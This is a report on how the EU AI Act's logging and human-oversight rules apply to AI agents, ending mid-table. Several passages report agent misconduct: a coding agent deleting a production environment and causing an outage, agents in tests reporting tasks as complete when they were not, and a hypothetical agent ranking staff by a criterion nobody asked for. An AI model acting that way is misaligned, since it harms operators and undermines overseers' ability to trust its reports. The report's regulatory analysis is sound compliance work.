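# Audit trails and human escalation for AI agents under the EU AI Act

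## What the AI Act requires on logging and human oversight, and from when

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its provisions start to apply in stages. The Act bans a small number of practices, sets transparency rules for some systems, such as chatbots, and reserves its strictest design requirements for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Two of those requirements are that, while a system is in use, it must be able to record events automatically and people must be able to oversee it.

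Both requirements are harder to meet for AI agents. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps, using software tools such as a database or an email account with little human involvement between steps. When a chatbot gives a bad answer, a person still has to act on it, but an agent can search, rank the results and send an email before anyone has checked them. Its records may then be the only account of what happened, and a person can prevent a bad action only if the agent pauses for approval first. For most systems, the Act doesn't specify which events the records must contain or when an agent must pause for approval.

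### The terms

The Act does not define agents. They fall under the general term "AI system", which, in the consolidated wording of Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers machine-based systems that operate with varying levels of autonomy and infer from their input how to generate outputs such as recommendations or decisions. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 AI Act* lists AI agents, along with chatbots and avatars, as systems that interact directly with people. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 to add "Agentic AI" to the list of technologies for which outside assessors can seek approval, but neither text sets separate rules for agents.

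An AI system can be high-risk under the Act in two ways. It can have a sensitive use listed in Annex III, such as recruitment. It can also be a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I, such as those on medical devices, if that product needs a third-party safety assessment.

The duties fall mainly on two parties, the provider and the deployer. The provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer uses the system under its own authority, other than for private purposes. For example, a company that sells an agent for screening job applications is a provider, and the employer that runs it is a deployer. The Act also covers providers and deployers outside the EU if the system's output is used in the EU.

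An event is one thing that happened and left a record, such as a call to a model or a decision by a person. The log is the automatically generated record of events. Traceability is how well someone can follow a system's functioning from its records.

### Articles 12 and 13: the capability to log, and the instructions

The record-keeping rule, set out on the European Commission's page *Article 12*, requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" over their lifetime. A system that logs during testing but not in production does not comply. Because this is a design requirement, it applies first to the provider.

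How much the system must record depends on its intended purpose. Article 12 asks for an appropriate level of traceability and then gives three purposes that the recorded events must serve:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, or may have undergone a substantial modification;
- helping the provider with post-market monitoring, its tracking of the system after sale;
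- letting the deployer monitor the system's operation.

The second part of the first purpose, detecting substantial modifications, is easy to overlook. A substantial modification is a change made after the system enters the market that the provider did not plan for in its original conformity assessment (the check that the system meets the Act's requirements) and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. A log would be of little use for detecting one unless it recorded which version of the system was running as well as what the system did.

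Article 12 specifies which fields to log in only one case, which is biometric. It sets no format and does not mention protection against tampering. A builder therefore has to decide what to log by asking, for each kind of event, whether someone would need a record of it for one of the three purposes.

The European Commission's *Article 13* requires the system to come with instructions for use that describe the human oversight measures and, "where relevant", the mechanisms that let deployers collect, store and interpret the logs properly. The instructions must also state the level of accuracy the deployer can expect and the circumstances that could lower it.

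Article 13 also requires the instructions to describe any changes to the system that the provider fixed in advance at the first conformity assessment. Because a substantial modification is by definition unplanned, a provider that expects to revise its agent has a reason to describe those revisions early.

The quality of these instructions matters a good deal because the deployer's own duties refer back to them. Article 12 requires that the system be capable of logging, but it does not require the deployer to leave logging switched on. Deployers must follow the instructions, however, so they must leave it on if the instructions require it.

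### Article 14: oversight in proportion

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. Oversight measures must match the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. Agents stand out for their autonomy. If two systems have the same purpose, the one that acts for longer without a person needs stronger measures.

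The measures can take two forms, and a provider may use either or both. It can build them into the system where that is technically feasible, or it can identify measures for the deployer to put in place. In both cases the provider must work them out before the system goes on the market. It must then supply the system in such a way that the people assigned to oversight can do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate":

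1. understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it well enough to detect anomalies and unexpected performance;
2. stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
3. interpret the output correctly;
4. decide not to use the system in a given situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
5. intervene in its operation, or halt it in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure.

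The list describes abilities and does not require anyone to approve each action. It also sets no threshold of uncertainty above which a case must go to a human. A provider could in principle satisfy the list with good monitoring and a working stop button.

For some agents that reading looks too generous. A reviewer can reverse a recommendation that is still in a queue, but not a rejection email that the candidate has already read. When an action is final, the fourth ability seems to mean something only if the reviewer can intervene before the action happens. The item on automation bias is also weaker than it may appear, because the provider must enable reviewers to remain aware of the tendency but doesn't have to show that they resist it.

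### Articles 19, 26 and 72: keeping the logs and watching the system

Once the system is running, both providers and deployers must keep its logs. Article 19, in the copy on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers to keep the automatically generated logs under their control, normally for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets a matching duty for deployers, also limited to logs under their control. Banks and other financial institutions subject to EU governance rules keep the logs as part of the records already required under financial services law.

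Under Article 26, the deployer must also assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. A junior employee who can see the agent's proposals but has no power to refuse them would not qualify. The deployer can decide how to organise its own staff and resources to carry out the oversight measures that the provider indicated.

The deployer must monitor the system based on its instructions. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor, and the market surveillance authority (the national regulator), without undue delay. The deployer must report a serious incident immediately, first to the provider. Serious incidents include deaths, serious damage and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights,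 so unlawful discrimination by a hiring agent could count even if nobody was physically hurt.

An employer must inform affected workers and their representatives before it uses a high-risk system at the workplace. Deployers of Annex III systems that make or assist decisions about people must tell those people that the system is in use. A deployer that controls the input data must also ensure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose.

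The European Commission's *Article 72* also requires the provider to collect, document and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime. The provider must use these data to evaluate whether the system still complies with the design requirements, including those on logging and oversight. Where relevant, the analysis must cover interaction with other AI systems, which matters for agents that hand work to one another. The European Commission's *Recital 155*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, explains that this monitoring should let providers learn from experience of use and correct problems in good time.

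Neither Article 72 nor Article 26 plainly entitles a provider to its customers' full logs. Under Article 72, the provider's data "may be provided by deployers", and under Article 26, deployers inform providers "where relevant". A provider that needs the full logs would do well to settle access by contract.

### The one case with a fixed list

The Act does specify what to record for one class of system, remote biometric identification. These systems identify people by comparing their biometric data with a reference database, typically at a distance and without their active involvement. A typical example is face recognition on a station camera. The Act treats biometric verification, such as checking a traveller's face against their own passport, separately.

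For these systems, Article 12 requires the logs to record at least the start and end date and time of each use, the reference database against which the system checked the input, the input data that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result.

The last item links the log to a special rule in Article 14. The deployer may not act or make a decision based on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The two-person requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. This exception concerns the number of people who must verify the identification, and the paragraph on minimum logging contains no similar exception.

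The list is of limited use as a template for other systems. It covers input that led to a match but not input that didn't, so an auditor could use the logs to examine false identifications but not cases where the system failed to recognise someone. The list was also clearly written for a single search with a single result. An agent's run, meaning everything it does on one task, may contain dozens of steps, and none of the four items covers them.

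### The dates, and what the 2026 amendment changed

None of the Chapter III duties described above applies yet. The original start date for Annex III systems was 2 August 2026, and some online copies of the Act still show it. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and to 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. The preamble cites late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities as the reasons.

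The new dates cover Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain the classification rules and Articles 12, 13, 14, 19 and 26. The amendment did not postpone Chapter IX, so Article 72, which is in that chapter, has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But it seems to have nothing to apply to yet, because no system is legally high-risk until the classification rules start, and the requirements a provider would monitor compliance with are not in force either.

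The Act also exempts a system until its design changes significantly if the first unit of that type and model was lawfully placed on the market or put into service before the relevant date. The exemption covers later units of the same design. A medical device may keep it for years. An agent whose developer replaces the underlying model every few months is less certain to keep it, although the amendment does not specify whether a new model counts as a significant design change. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed.

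The amendment did not change the wording of Articles 12, 13, 14, 19 or 26. It changed one paragraph of Article 72. The Commission no longer has to impose a binding template for the provider's monitoring plan, but it must issue guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the Annex III date.

Changes elsewhere in the Act have some effect on these duties:

- For Annex I systems, the Commission can now limit Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 where product law already gives equivalent or higher protection. Articles 12, 13, 14 and 19 fall inside that range; Articles 26 and 72 do not. The Commission must adopt the details by 2 August 2027.
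- Machinery has moved almost wholly out of the Act. The Commission must write corresponding requirements, logging and oversight included, into the EU's machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.
- The general duty on AI literacy is softer. Providers and deployers must take measures to support their staff's knowledge of AI, without guaranteeing any particular level. The separate demand for competent reviewers in Article 26 stands.

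### Fines

Breaches of most provider and deployer duties carry fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, a reproduction of the amended text. The often-cited ceiling of €35 million or 7% applies to prohibited practices. Springlex's *Article 99 Penalties* states that the higher of the two figures applies. For most duties, the 3% figure is higher once turnover exceeds €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €2 billion faces a maximum fine of €60 million, while one with €100 million faces a maximum of €15 million. The lower figure applies to small and medium-sized enterprises and, since the amendment, to somewhat larger "small mid-caps".

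A provider that fails to keep logs falls into this 3% tier because it breaches Article 16, which lists provider duties. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* shows that these duties include keeping the logs that are under the provider's control. A third tier, of €7.5 million or 1%, covers giving misleading information to authorities, which could include a doctored log.

National authorities will do most of the enforcement. However, when the same company builds both the general-purpose model and the system on top of it, the Commission's AI Office supervises that system, with some carve-outs. Under the amendment, the Office may copy records during inspections and order a company to retain data. It may also fine a breach of any applicable provision at the 3% level. The national authority would normally supervise an agent built on another company's model.

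### Harmonised standards

The articles give little detail, so the Act relies mainly on harmonised standards for the practical content. The Commission asks the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write them. After a standard is published, the Commission reviews it against the Act and, if satisfied, cites it in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Citation gives the standard legal effect. A provider that follows it gets a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities must start by assuming its system complies.

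The European Commission's standardisation request limits the presumption of conformity to the requirements "covered by those standards or parts thereof". Following a standard is voluntary, so a provider may meet Article 12 in its own way, but it then has to show that it complies.

| Standard | Subject | Status at the end of 2026 | Presumption of conformity |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286:2026 | Quality management | Cited in October 2026 | Yes, for what it covers |
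| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Draft | None yet |
| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency | Draft | None yet |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | Draft | None yet |
| ISO/IEC 24970 | AI system logging | Reached final draft in June 2026 | None |

EN 18286 was the first standard to arrive. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a quality management system standard for organisations that provide AI systems, which means it covers how a company runs its compliance work. Meeting the standard does not ensure adequate logs or effective oversight, and a buyer should not accept it as evidence of either.

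The draft standards that would help are late. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to have the key standards ready by the fourth quarter of 2026, including a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts (*Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). As that quarter ends, the logging, transparency and oversight parts of prEN 18229 are still drafts. ISO/IEC 24970 is further along, but as an international standard it could give a presumption of conformity only if the European bodies adopted it and the Commission then cited it.

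Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates the adoption of EN 18286 to 12 July 2026 and the legal effect of its citation to 14 October, about three months later. If the logging and oversight standards take roughly as long, CEN and CENELEC would have to adopt them by the end of August 2027 for providers to have the presumption of conformity on 2 December. Until they are adopted, anyone designing an agent is working from drafts that may still change.

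Some of the product laws listed in Annex I let a manufacturer skip the outside assessor if it has applied harmonised standards. Under the amended Article 43, the manufacturer can do this only if it has also applied harmonised standards, or substitute specifications from the Commission, that cover all of the Act's design requirements for high-risk systems. Those requirements include logging and human oversight, so a manufacturer cannot skip the assessor if either one is not covered.

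## Deciding whether an agent is high-risk and who must keep its logs

The logging and oversight duties apply only to high-risk systems, so a provider must first classify its agent. The provider does this itself before the agent goes on the market, and the market surveillance authority can check the classification later. The main guide is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, and the draft may still change. The Commission has said it will adopt the final version by the end of 2026, according to *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026*, a blog post by the compliance vendor Secure Privacy.

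### The procedure

A provider can classify an agent in four steps:

1. List everything the agent can do outside its own software, such as sending an email or changing a database, and the people each action affects.
2. Compare the agent's intended purpose with the uses in Annex III and the products in Annex I.
3. If the purpose matches Annex III, test whether an exemption in Article 6(3) applies. None does if the agent profiles individuals.
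4. Document the reasoning and, if relying on an exemption, register the agent in the EU database.

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) recommends listing an agent's actions, though the Act does not require it, because most agents share the same basic design, a language model that calls software tools. Their legal status depends less on that design than on the field they work in, the actions they take and whose rights those actions affect. An agent that screens CVs is high-risk even if it uses the same technology as one that summarises meeting notes, which is not high-risk.

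The legal test is still the intended purpose, meaning the use the provider describes in its instructions, sales materials, public statements and technical documentation. The list of actions is used to check that description. If a company sells a "calendar assistant" and the list includes drafting rejection letters, the company has to change either the description or the agent.

Annex III covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. It classes only the uses listed within each area as high-risk, so an agent is not high-risk merely because a school or a bank uses it. Annex I matters only for agents that are, or form part of, regulated products such as medical devices.

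### Nine kinds of agent

Nannini and colleagues sort agents into nine categories: customer service, recruitment, coding, finance, sales and marketing, research, IT operations, healthcare and personal assistance. For each category, they list typical actions, the outside systems involved and the laws those actions trigger.

Their recruitment agent screens CVs, ranks candidates, schedules interviews and drafts rejection emails. Its ordinary work falls under a use listed in Annex III, so it is high-risk regardless of how its provider describes the technology.

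A customer service agent that looks up orders, answers questions and processes refunds normally has to meet only transparency and data protection rules, but it can become high-risk if a company builds it into credit or insurance decisions. A coding agent that writes, tests and deploys software also falls outside Annex III in ordinary use. If its code goes into products with digital elements, the relevant law is the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for such products.

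The taxonomy is a starting point, and some of its entries are too broad. For example, it labels healthcare agents high-risk "by definition", but the accompanying analysis limits this to agents that meet the definition of a medical device. An agent that only books appointments probably doesn't meet that definition.

### The exemptions, and why few agents qualify

Article 6(3) exempts a system with an Annex III use if it is intended for one of four things:

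- performing a narrow procedural task, such as detecting duplicate documents;
- improving the result of a human activity that is already complete;
- detecting patterns in past human decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing those decisions unless a person properly reviews them;
- preparing for an assessment, for instance by indexing files.

Meeting one exemption condition is enough, and the provider does not have to prove separately that the risk is low. But the European Commission reads the exemptions narrowly and allows them only where the system does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. Sorting school applications by grade level qualifies. Marking documents as "useful" or "less useful" does not count as a narrow procedural task, and a system that recommends an outcome in a specific case goes beyond preparing for the assessment.

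Adding a human reviewer doesn't exempt an agent either. Human involvement can help show that the agent's own task is minor, but it doesn't change the system's purpose. If a provider requires human approval for every rejection, the agent is still high-risk, although the approval step meets part of what Article 14 requires.

An agent that profiles people cannot qualify for any of the four exemptions. The Act uses the definition of profiling from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate personal aspects of someone, such as their performance at work or reliability. Predicting who will do a job well is profiling, though sorting people by age is not necessarily profiling.

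A provider can't avoid the rules by splitting an agent into harmless-looking modules, because the draft guidelines treat linked components that jointly serve a high-risk purpose as one system. One paragraph goes further and appears to deny the exemption to any component of an agentic system. This is hard to reconcile with other passages, which tie the rule to a high-risk purpose and keep the exemption for procedural functions that are genuinely separable. The narrower reading seems better, and the final guidelines should confirm it.

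A provider that claims an exemption must record the intended purpose, the Annex III use it matches, the condition the provider relies on and why the system does not do profiling. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) notes that the 2026 amendment simplifies the registration that follows. Buyers can look up the agent in the registration database. Authorities can reclassify the agent and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules.

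### A recruitment agent

In an invented example, a company builds a recruitment agent on another company's model and sells it, and an employer uses it to handle 2,000 applications a month. The agent compares each application with the job description and proposes whether to reject the candidate. It makes 12 model calls and produces 30 events per application, or 24,000 calls and 60,000 events a month. It proposes rejecting 1,400 applicants a month, or 70%.

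This agent is high-risk because Annex III, point 4(a), covers systems intended to analyse and filter job applications and to evaluate candidates. The system doesn't have to make the final decision, as long as it appreciably influences the process. On its *Employment* page, the European Commission describes a similar tool, which ranks candidates for recruiters who can override it. The Commission classifies that tool as high-risk because the rankings are a primary input to the recruiters' decisions. The invented agent also uses candidates' personal data to judge how well they would suit a job. This is profiling, which rules out every exemption.

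Some of the agent's functions would be exempt if the company sold them separately. According to the same page, systems that schedule interviews, acknowledge applications or organise CVs in a searchable database are exempt. When the company combines those functions with candidate scoring in one agent, the Commission's approach is to assess the combination.

For this system, the seller is the provider, the employer is the deployer, and the model supplier is neither. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with a bank's software and compliance teams on the same arrangement, a recruitment system that uses an outside company's model. They place final responsibility for compliance on the system's provider, even though it may struggle to get the technical information it needs from the model supplier.

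### When a user gives a general-purpose agent a high-risk task

Suppose instead that an employee asks a general-purpose office agent to pick the best ten job applications from a folder, and that the agent's provider never mentioned recruitment.

Whether an agent is high-risk depends in principle on the purpose its provider intends, not the employee's purpose in using it. But under the draft guidelines, an agent that its provider presents as suitable for almost any task also counts as intended for high-risk tasks unless the provider consistently excludes them, particularly where such uses are feasible and foreseeable. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the marketing suggests otherwise. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads this as in effect a presumption that broadly marketed systems are high-risk, and notes that many providers advertise their products for recruitment and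 legal research.

A provider could object that the draft guidelines turn reasonably foreseeable misuse into intended purpose. The Act distinguishes the two, and the European Commission itself describes misuse as falling outside the intended purpose. The likely answer is that a use is hardly misuse if the provider advertised the agent for every purpose and excluded none. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) welcomes the draft for its clarity but describes it as unsettled whether authorities may look past the stated purpose to how people actually use an agent.

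*Boiling the Frog* (2026), which introduces a safety benchmark for agents, considers an employee who filters applications in this way and concludes that the provider's duties fall on the company behind the general-purpose agent. Part of its argument is weak because it relies on the Commission's statement that human involvement cannot change a system's purpose. That statement is about human oversight, not users who find a new use for the tool. Under the draft guidelines, the conclusion is right only if the company did not exclude recruitment from the agent's uses.

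If the company did exclude it, Article 25 may shift the duties to the employer. Springlex's *Article 25 Responsibilities along the AI value chain* reproduces the rule, under which a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party becomes the provider if it does any of the following:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market;
- makes a substantial modification to such a system, and the system remains high-risk;
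- changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk.

An employer fits the last description if it sets up an office agent to screen candidates even though the provider's instructions clearly rule this out. It would then be responsible for designing the logging and oversight of a product it did not build. It might also get little help, because Article 25 does not require the original provider to hand over documentation if that provider clearly ruled out turning the system into a high-risk one.

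It is less clear whether one employee's prompt is enough to change the "intended purpose" or the employer has to adopt the practice. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25. Until they appear, an employer would be wise to forbid this use or buy an agent designed for it. Nannini and colleagues describe a similar choice for providers of general-purpose agent platforms, who can either exclude high-risk uses by contract and by technical means or design for the strictest rules that foreseeable uses would trigger.

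### Does the Act fit agents at all?

The Commission has published little specifically about agents. *Regulating AI Agents* quotes a Commission FAQ that treats an agent as an AI system containing at least one general-purpose model. *AI agents covered by EU rules 'mainly' as general-purpose AI systems* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that EU technology chief Henna Virkkunen held a similar view and that the AI Office was still assessing the new risks.

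*Mind The Gap* (2026) calls the Act's reliance on a static intended purpose its foundational flaw, because agents work out new ways to reach a goal while they run. This seems to be a real weakness. Suppose a manager asks an agent to fill next week's shifts, and the agent ranks staff by punctuality without being told to. Allocating work based on individual behaviour is an Annex III use, but the provider may not have foreseen it when it classified the agent.

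The Act regulates models and systems separately, so a company that takes an openly available model, builds an agent around it and connects it to a live database is the agent's provider. If the company also uses the agent, it is the deployer as well. The paper's other main example is therefore less convincing, because it uses such a company to argue that the distinction between provider and deployer no longer holds.

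In *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents*, Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026) accept that the Act applies to agents but argue that it falls short in practice. For example, the accuracy requirement assumes that outputs are right or wrong, which poorly suits a task such as allocating housing assistance while balancing speed, equity and fraud prevention. They also point out that an agent's actions may be irreversible, which limits what oversight can do.

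The usual reply is that the Act's definition of an AI system already covers agents. Nannini and colleagues go through the definition element by element. The phrase "varying levels of autonomy" covers agents that need approval for each step as well as those that need none, and influencing "physical or virtual environments" covers tool use. They think the Act deliberately has no separate category for agents, so that it would not need rewriting with each new design. But Gardhouse and Oueslati criticise what the Act requires of agents, not whether it covers them. Nannini and colleagues partly agree with that criticism, since they conclude that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts untraceably cannot currently comply.

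### Who controls the logs

Once an agent is high-risk, its provider and its deployer must each keep the logs under their own control. The Act does not define control. A sensible reading is that a party controls a log if it can store, export or delete it, and in that case a good deal depends on where the software runs. If the recruitment agent ran on the employer's servers, the employer would probably control most of its log. Suppose instead that the provider hosts it as an online service:

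| Party | What it holds | Must it keep logs? | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model supplier | Its own record of 24,000 model calls a month, including the exact model version | No | It may delete the records early or not disclose the version |
| Agent provider | The agent's log of 60,000 events a month | Yes, under Article 19 | It sees what the agent asked a tool to do, but not always the result |
| Tool operators (email, calendar, applicant database) | Delivery records and changes to data | No | Their records may not match up with the agent's log |
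| Employer | Applications, final hiring decisions and anything recruiters decide outside the agent | Yes, under Article 26, for logs it controls | It may have no copy of the agent's log |

The "No" entries refer only to the duties for high-risk systems; a supplier may still have to keep records under other laws. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) makes the general point that real supply chains are often far more complex than the roles the Act assigns.

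These gaps matter when someone asks about a particular case. Suppose a candidate challenges her rejection four months later. The employer knows that it rejected her, but the agent's reasons for proposing the rejection are in the provider's log. Only the model supplier may know which version of the model scored her application, and the email operator knows whether the rejection reached her. If the model supplier or the email operator has deleted its records, the account will be incomplete even if the provider and the employer kept every log they controlled. Punzi and colleagues describe how missing information affects each party down the chain, so that the provider cannot gather the evidence it needs, the deployer struggles to oversee the system, and the person affected bears the consequences.

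Article 25(4) offers a partial remedy. The provider of a high-risk system and a third party that supplies a model, tool, service or component for it must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other assistance that the provider needs to comply. The duty does not extend to suppliers of free and open-source tools, unless they supply a general-purpose model. The article doesn't mention logs specifically, but for the recruitment agent the agreement with the model supplier should secure at least:

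- the exact model version behind each answer, and notice before it changes;
- retention of the supplier's records for at least as long as the provider must keep its own, or a copy of them;
- an identifier for each call that appears in both companies' records;
- a deadline for handing over records after an incident or a request from an authority, including after the contract ends.

Model suppliers must also give the provider technical documentation under the Act's separate rules for general-purpose models. The documentation explains what the model can and cannot do, but it does not record what happened to an individual candidate's application.

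The provider can close much of the gap on its own by recording each request it sends to the model and each answer it receives. It can do less about tools the employer chose. If the agent uses the employer's existing email service, the provider may have no contract with that service's operator, and the employer will have to arrange access to the service's records. Article 25(4) doesn't cover the relationship between the provider and the employer either. The employer should negotiate a right to export the agent's log in a usable format, preferably before it buys.

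### Agents that are not high-risk

The duties to log events, keep the logs and assign human oversight do not apply to an agent that is not high-risk. According to *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026), the Act instead encourages codes of conduct and voluntary compliance with the high-risk requirements. The transparency rules in Article 50 still apply where relevant, and have applied since 2 August 2026, as the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) explain. For example, a customer service agent must tell customers that they are dealing with an AI system. The GDPR also applies whenever an agent handles personal data.

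Builders may still want logs, because an agent can do a lot of damage without being high-risk. Gardhouse and Oueslati report that in December 2025 Amazon's coding agent Kiro deleted a production environment and triggered a 13-hour regional outage of the company's cloud service. An engineer repairing that kind of damage needs to know which commands the agent ran and in what order. AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the New Rules for Building AI Agents* describes a more routine case, in which a company has to explain which policy allowed an agent to make a payment and who could have stopped it.

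Logs could also help a provider in a legal dispute. The EU's product liability rules let a manufacturer argue that a product left its control against its will. In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), the legal researcher Gianmarco Gori asks whether that argument should be enough for AI, or whether regulators should examine what the provider did to prevent the harm. If regulators do examine this, good records would help the provider show what it did.

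An agent's classification can also change. The Commission can add uses to Annex III, an authority may reject a provider's claim to an exemption, and a customer may use an agent for a high-risk purpose its provider didn't plan for. Logging added at that point will not recover earlier events.

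## Choosing which events to log

A provider can turn the three purposes in Article 12 into a list of events by starting from its risk register. The register, normally produced during the risk management that Article 9 requires, lists what could go wrong and what the provider does about each risk. For each risk, the provider asks which event would show that it was happening. It then asks which events it needs for post-market monitoring and which ones the deployer needs to see while the system runs.

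### From a risk to an event

For some risks, it is easy to identify which event to log. The recruitment agent might misread a scanned CV, miss half of the applicant's work history, and propose rejecting her as a result. The software should log any failed or partial reading of the file, because that would reveal the problem.

Other risks show up only in a combination of events. If a rejection email goes out before a recruiter has approved it, the email itself looks normal. The fault is the missing approval, so the log needs to record both approvals and emails, with a way to match them.

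Discrimination is harder to catch. Suppose the agent rejects applicants over 55 more often than equally qualified younger ones. No error occurs, and no single proposal looks wrong. Finding the pattern requires comparing many proposals, so the log has to include all of them, even the routine ones. The comparison also requires the applicants' ages, which may be in the employer's records rather than the provider's log.

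The source of a record also matters. Nannini and colleagues cite tests by Shapira and colleagues in which agents reported tasks as complete when the underlying system's state showed otherwise. An agent's statement that it sent an email is weak evidence that it did, so the software around the model should also record the email service's response.

For post-market monitoring, the provider chooses events based on what it wants to know about the agent's performance, such as how often recruiters overturn its proposals. Some relevant information, such as candidates' complaints, reaches the employer by other routes and won't be in the agent's log, but Article 72 allows the provider to use other sources. The deployer has to notice a risk or a serious incident early enough to suspend the agent, so it needs to see warnings, failures and its own recruiters' interventions.

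### The Spanish records guide

Spain's AI supervisory agency has published a guide to this work (AESIA, 2025), developed in the country's pilot regulatory sandbox, where companies try out compliance with help from the authorities. The guide is not legally binding and is meant as practical advice until the harmonised standards are ready. The December 2025 version predates the amendment of the Act.

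AESIA divides the design of a record into five steps:

1. Identify why someone needs the record.
2. Set specific objectives for it.
3. Define its scope, including what to record and for how long to keep it.
4. Design its fields and choose the tools for capturing and storing it.
5. Name the people responsible for it.

The provider goes through these steps for each of the three purposes in Article 12, but only after setting up its risk management, post-market monitoring and oversight measures. For risks, AESIA wants the provider to decide, for every measure in the risk register, whether it needs evidence of a certain event and, if so, which record will supply it. The provider writes the decision next to the measure, so that an auditor can tell whether a missing event type was left out deliberately or by mistake.

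The guide also lists 19 attributes that records often contain, including the time of each action, the user's identity, the model version and settings, the input data and their source, the output, alerts, and links to related records. The attributes are best chosen to suit each event, since some do not apply to every event. For example, the accuracy of a hiring proposal is not known when the agent makes it.

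One of AESIA's worked examples is a system that evaluates employees for promotion. The need is to prevent discrimination. The objectives include detecting bias and monitoring how the human resources team uses the system. The resulting record contains:

- the date and time of each action;
- the user who performed it;
- the profile of each candidate;
- the scores, comments and notes from each assessment;
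- the decision that followed and the reasons for it;
- alerts about discriminatory patterns, such as frequent promotion of one gender.

The example covers human decisions well, because it records what people decided and why, along with the system's output. But it has no entry for changes to the system, although the general list includes the model version and AESIA's biometric example includes software updates. If the provider replaced the model in March and promotions of women fell in April, the log would show the fall but not the replacement. A log copied from this example would therefore serve only part of the first purpose in Article 12.

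### What the draft standards add

ISO/IEC 24970 is the technical specification for logging in AI systems. The European draft standard, prEN 18229-1, builds on it and relates the requirements to the Act. Both were still unfinished when Smith (2026) described them in June in *Two standards, one architecture*. Smith also co-authored *AI Agents Under EU Law*.

The public sample of the European draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), shows a structure close to the method above. The contents list has four groups of events:

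- events that help people analyse hazardous situations, spread over two clauses;
- events that indicate potential substantial modifications;
- events for post-market monitoring;
- events that support the deployer's own monitoring.

Another clause covers continual reassessment of the events to log. AESIA similarly recommends that providers repeat the whole exercise at intervals that depend on how often the system or its context changes.

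The draft links its general requirements to levels of traceability. The contents list from DIN, the German standards body, includes a table of these levels and another summarising the events to log. The levels are in the full draft, which standards bodies sell. To choose events, the provider will also need the risk management standard that the draft refers to, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), which was also a draft in May.

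VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German electrotechnical association, lists three triggers for logging under the 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 24970: routine operation, automated monitoring such as performance or safety checks, and interventions by people. These triggers are useful for checking a finished list of events. If the recruitment agent's log contains thousands of model calls but no interventions by recruiters, either the recruiters never intervene or nobody records it when they do.

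The 2025 draft includes a sample data structure but does not require a fixed schema. An earlier proposal for a logging standard, BSI's *AI system logging*, included plans for machine-readable formats. Leaving the format open makes the standard easier to apply to different systems, but an agent provider and its supplier could both follow it and still produce incompatible logs.

### Events that may show a substantial modification

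The log must also help identify any substantial modification, after which the system counts as new and needs a new conformity assessment. Schnurr (2026) notes in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* that this burden may be reduced, because the Commission's Blue Guide on EU product rules says companies need not repeat tests on aspects the change did not affect.

Schnurr gives the example of a retailer that buys a system for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs. Its HR department then uses the system to assess existing employees for promotion, feeds in attendance and performance data, and adds a feature that analyses videos of candidates. If the original assessment did not anticipate these changes, they are likely to be a substantial modification. Schnurr also describes four smaller changes whose status is less clear. A log could reveal each of them through a different event:

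| Change in Schnurr's example | Event that would reveal it |
|---|---|
| The retailer extends the system from entry-level jobs to all vacancies | A new vacancy, with the type of job |
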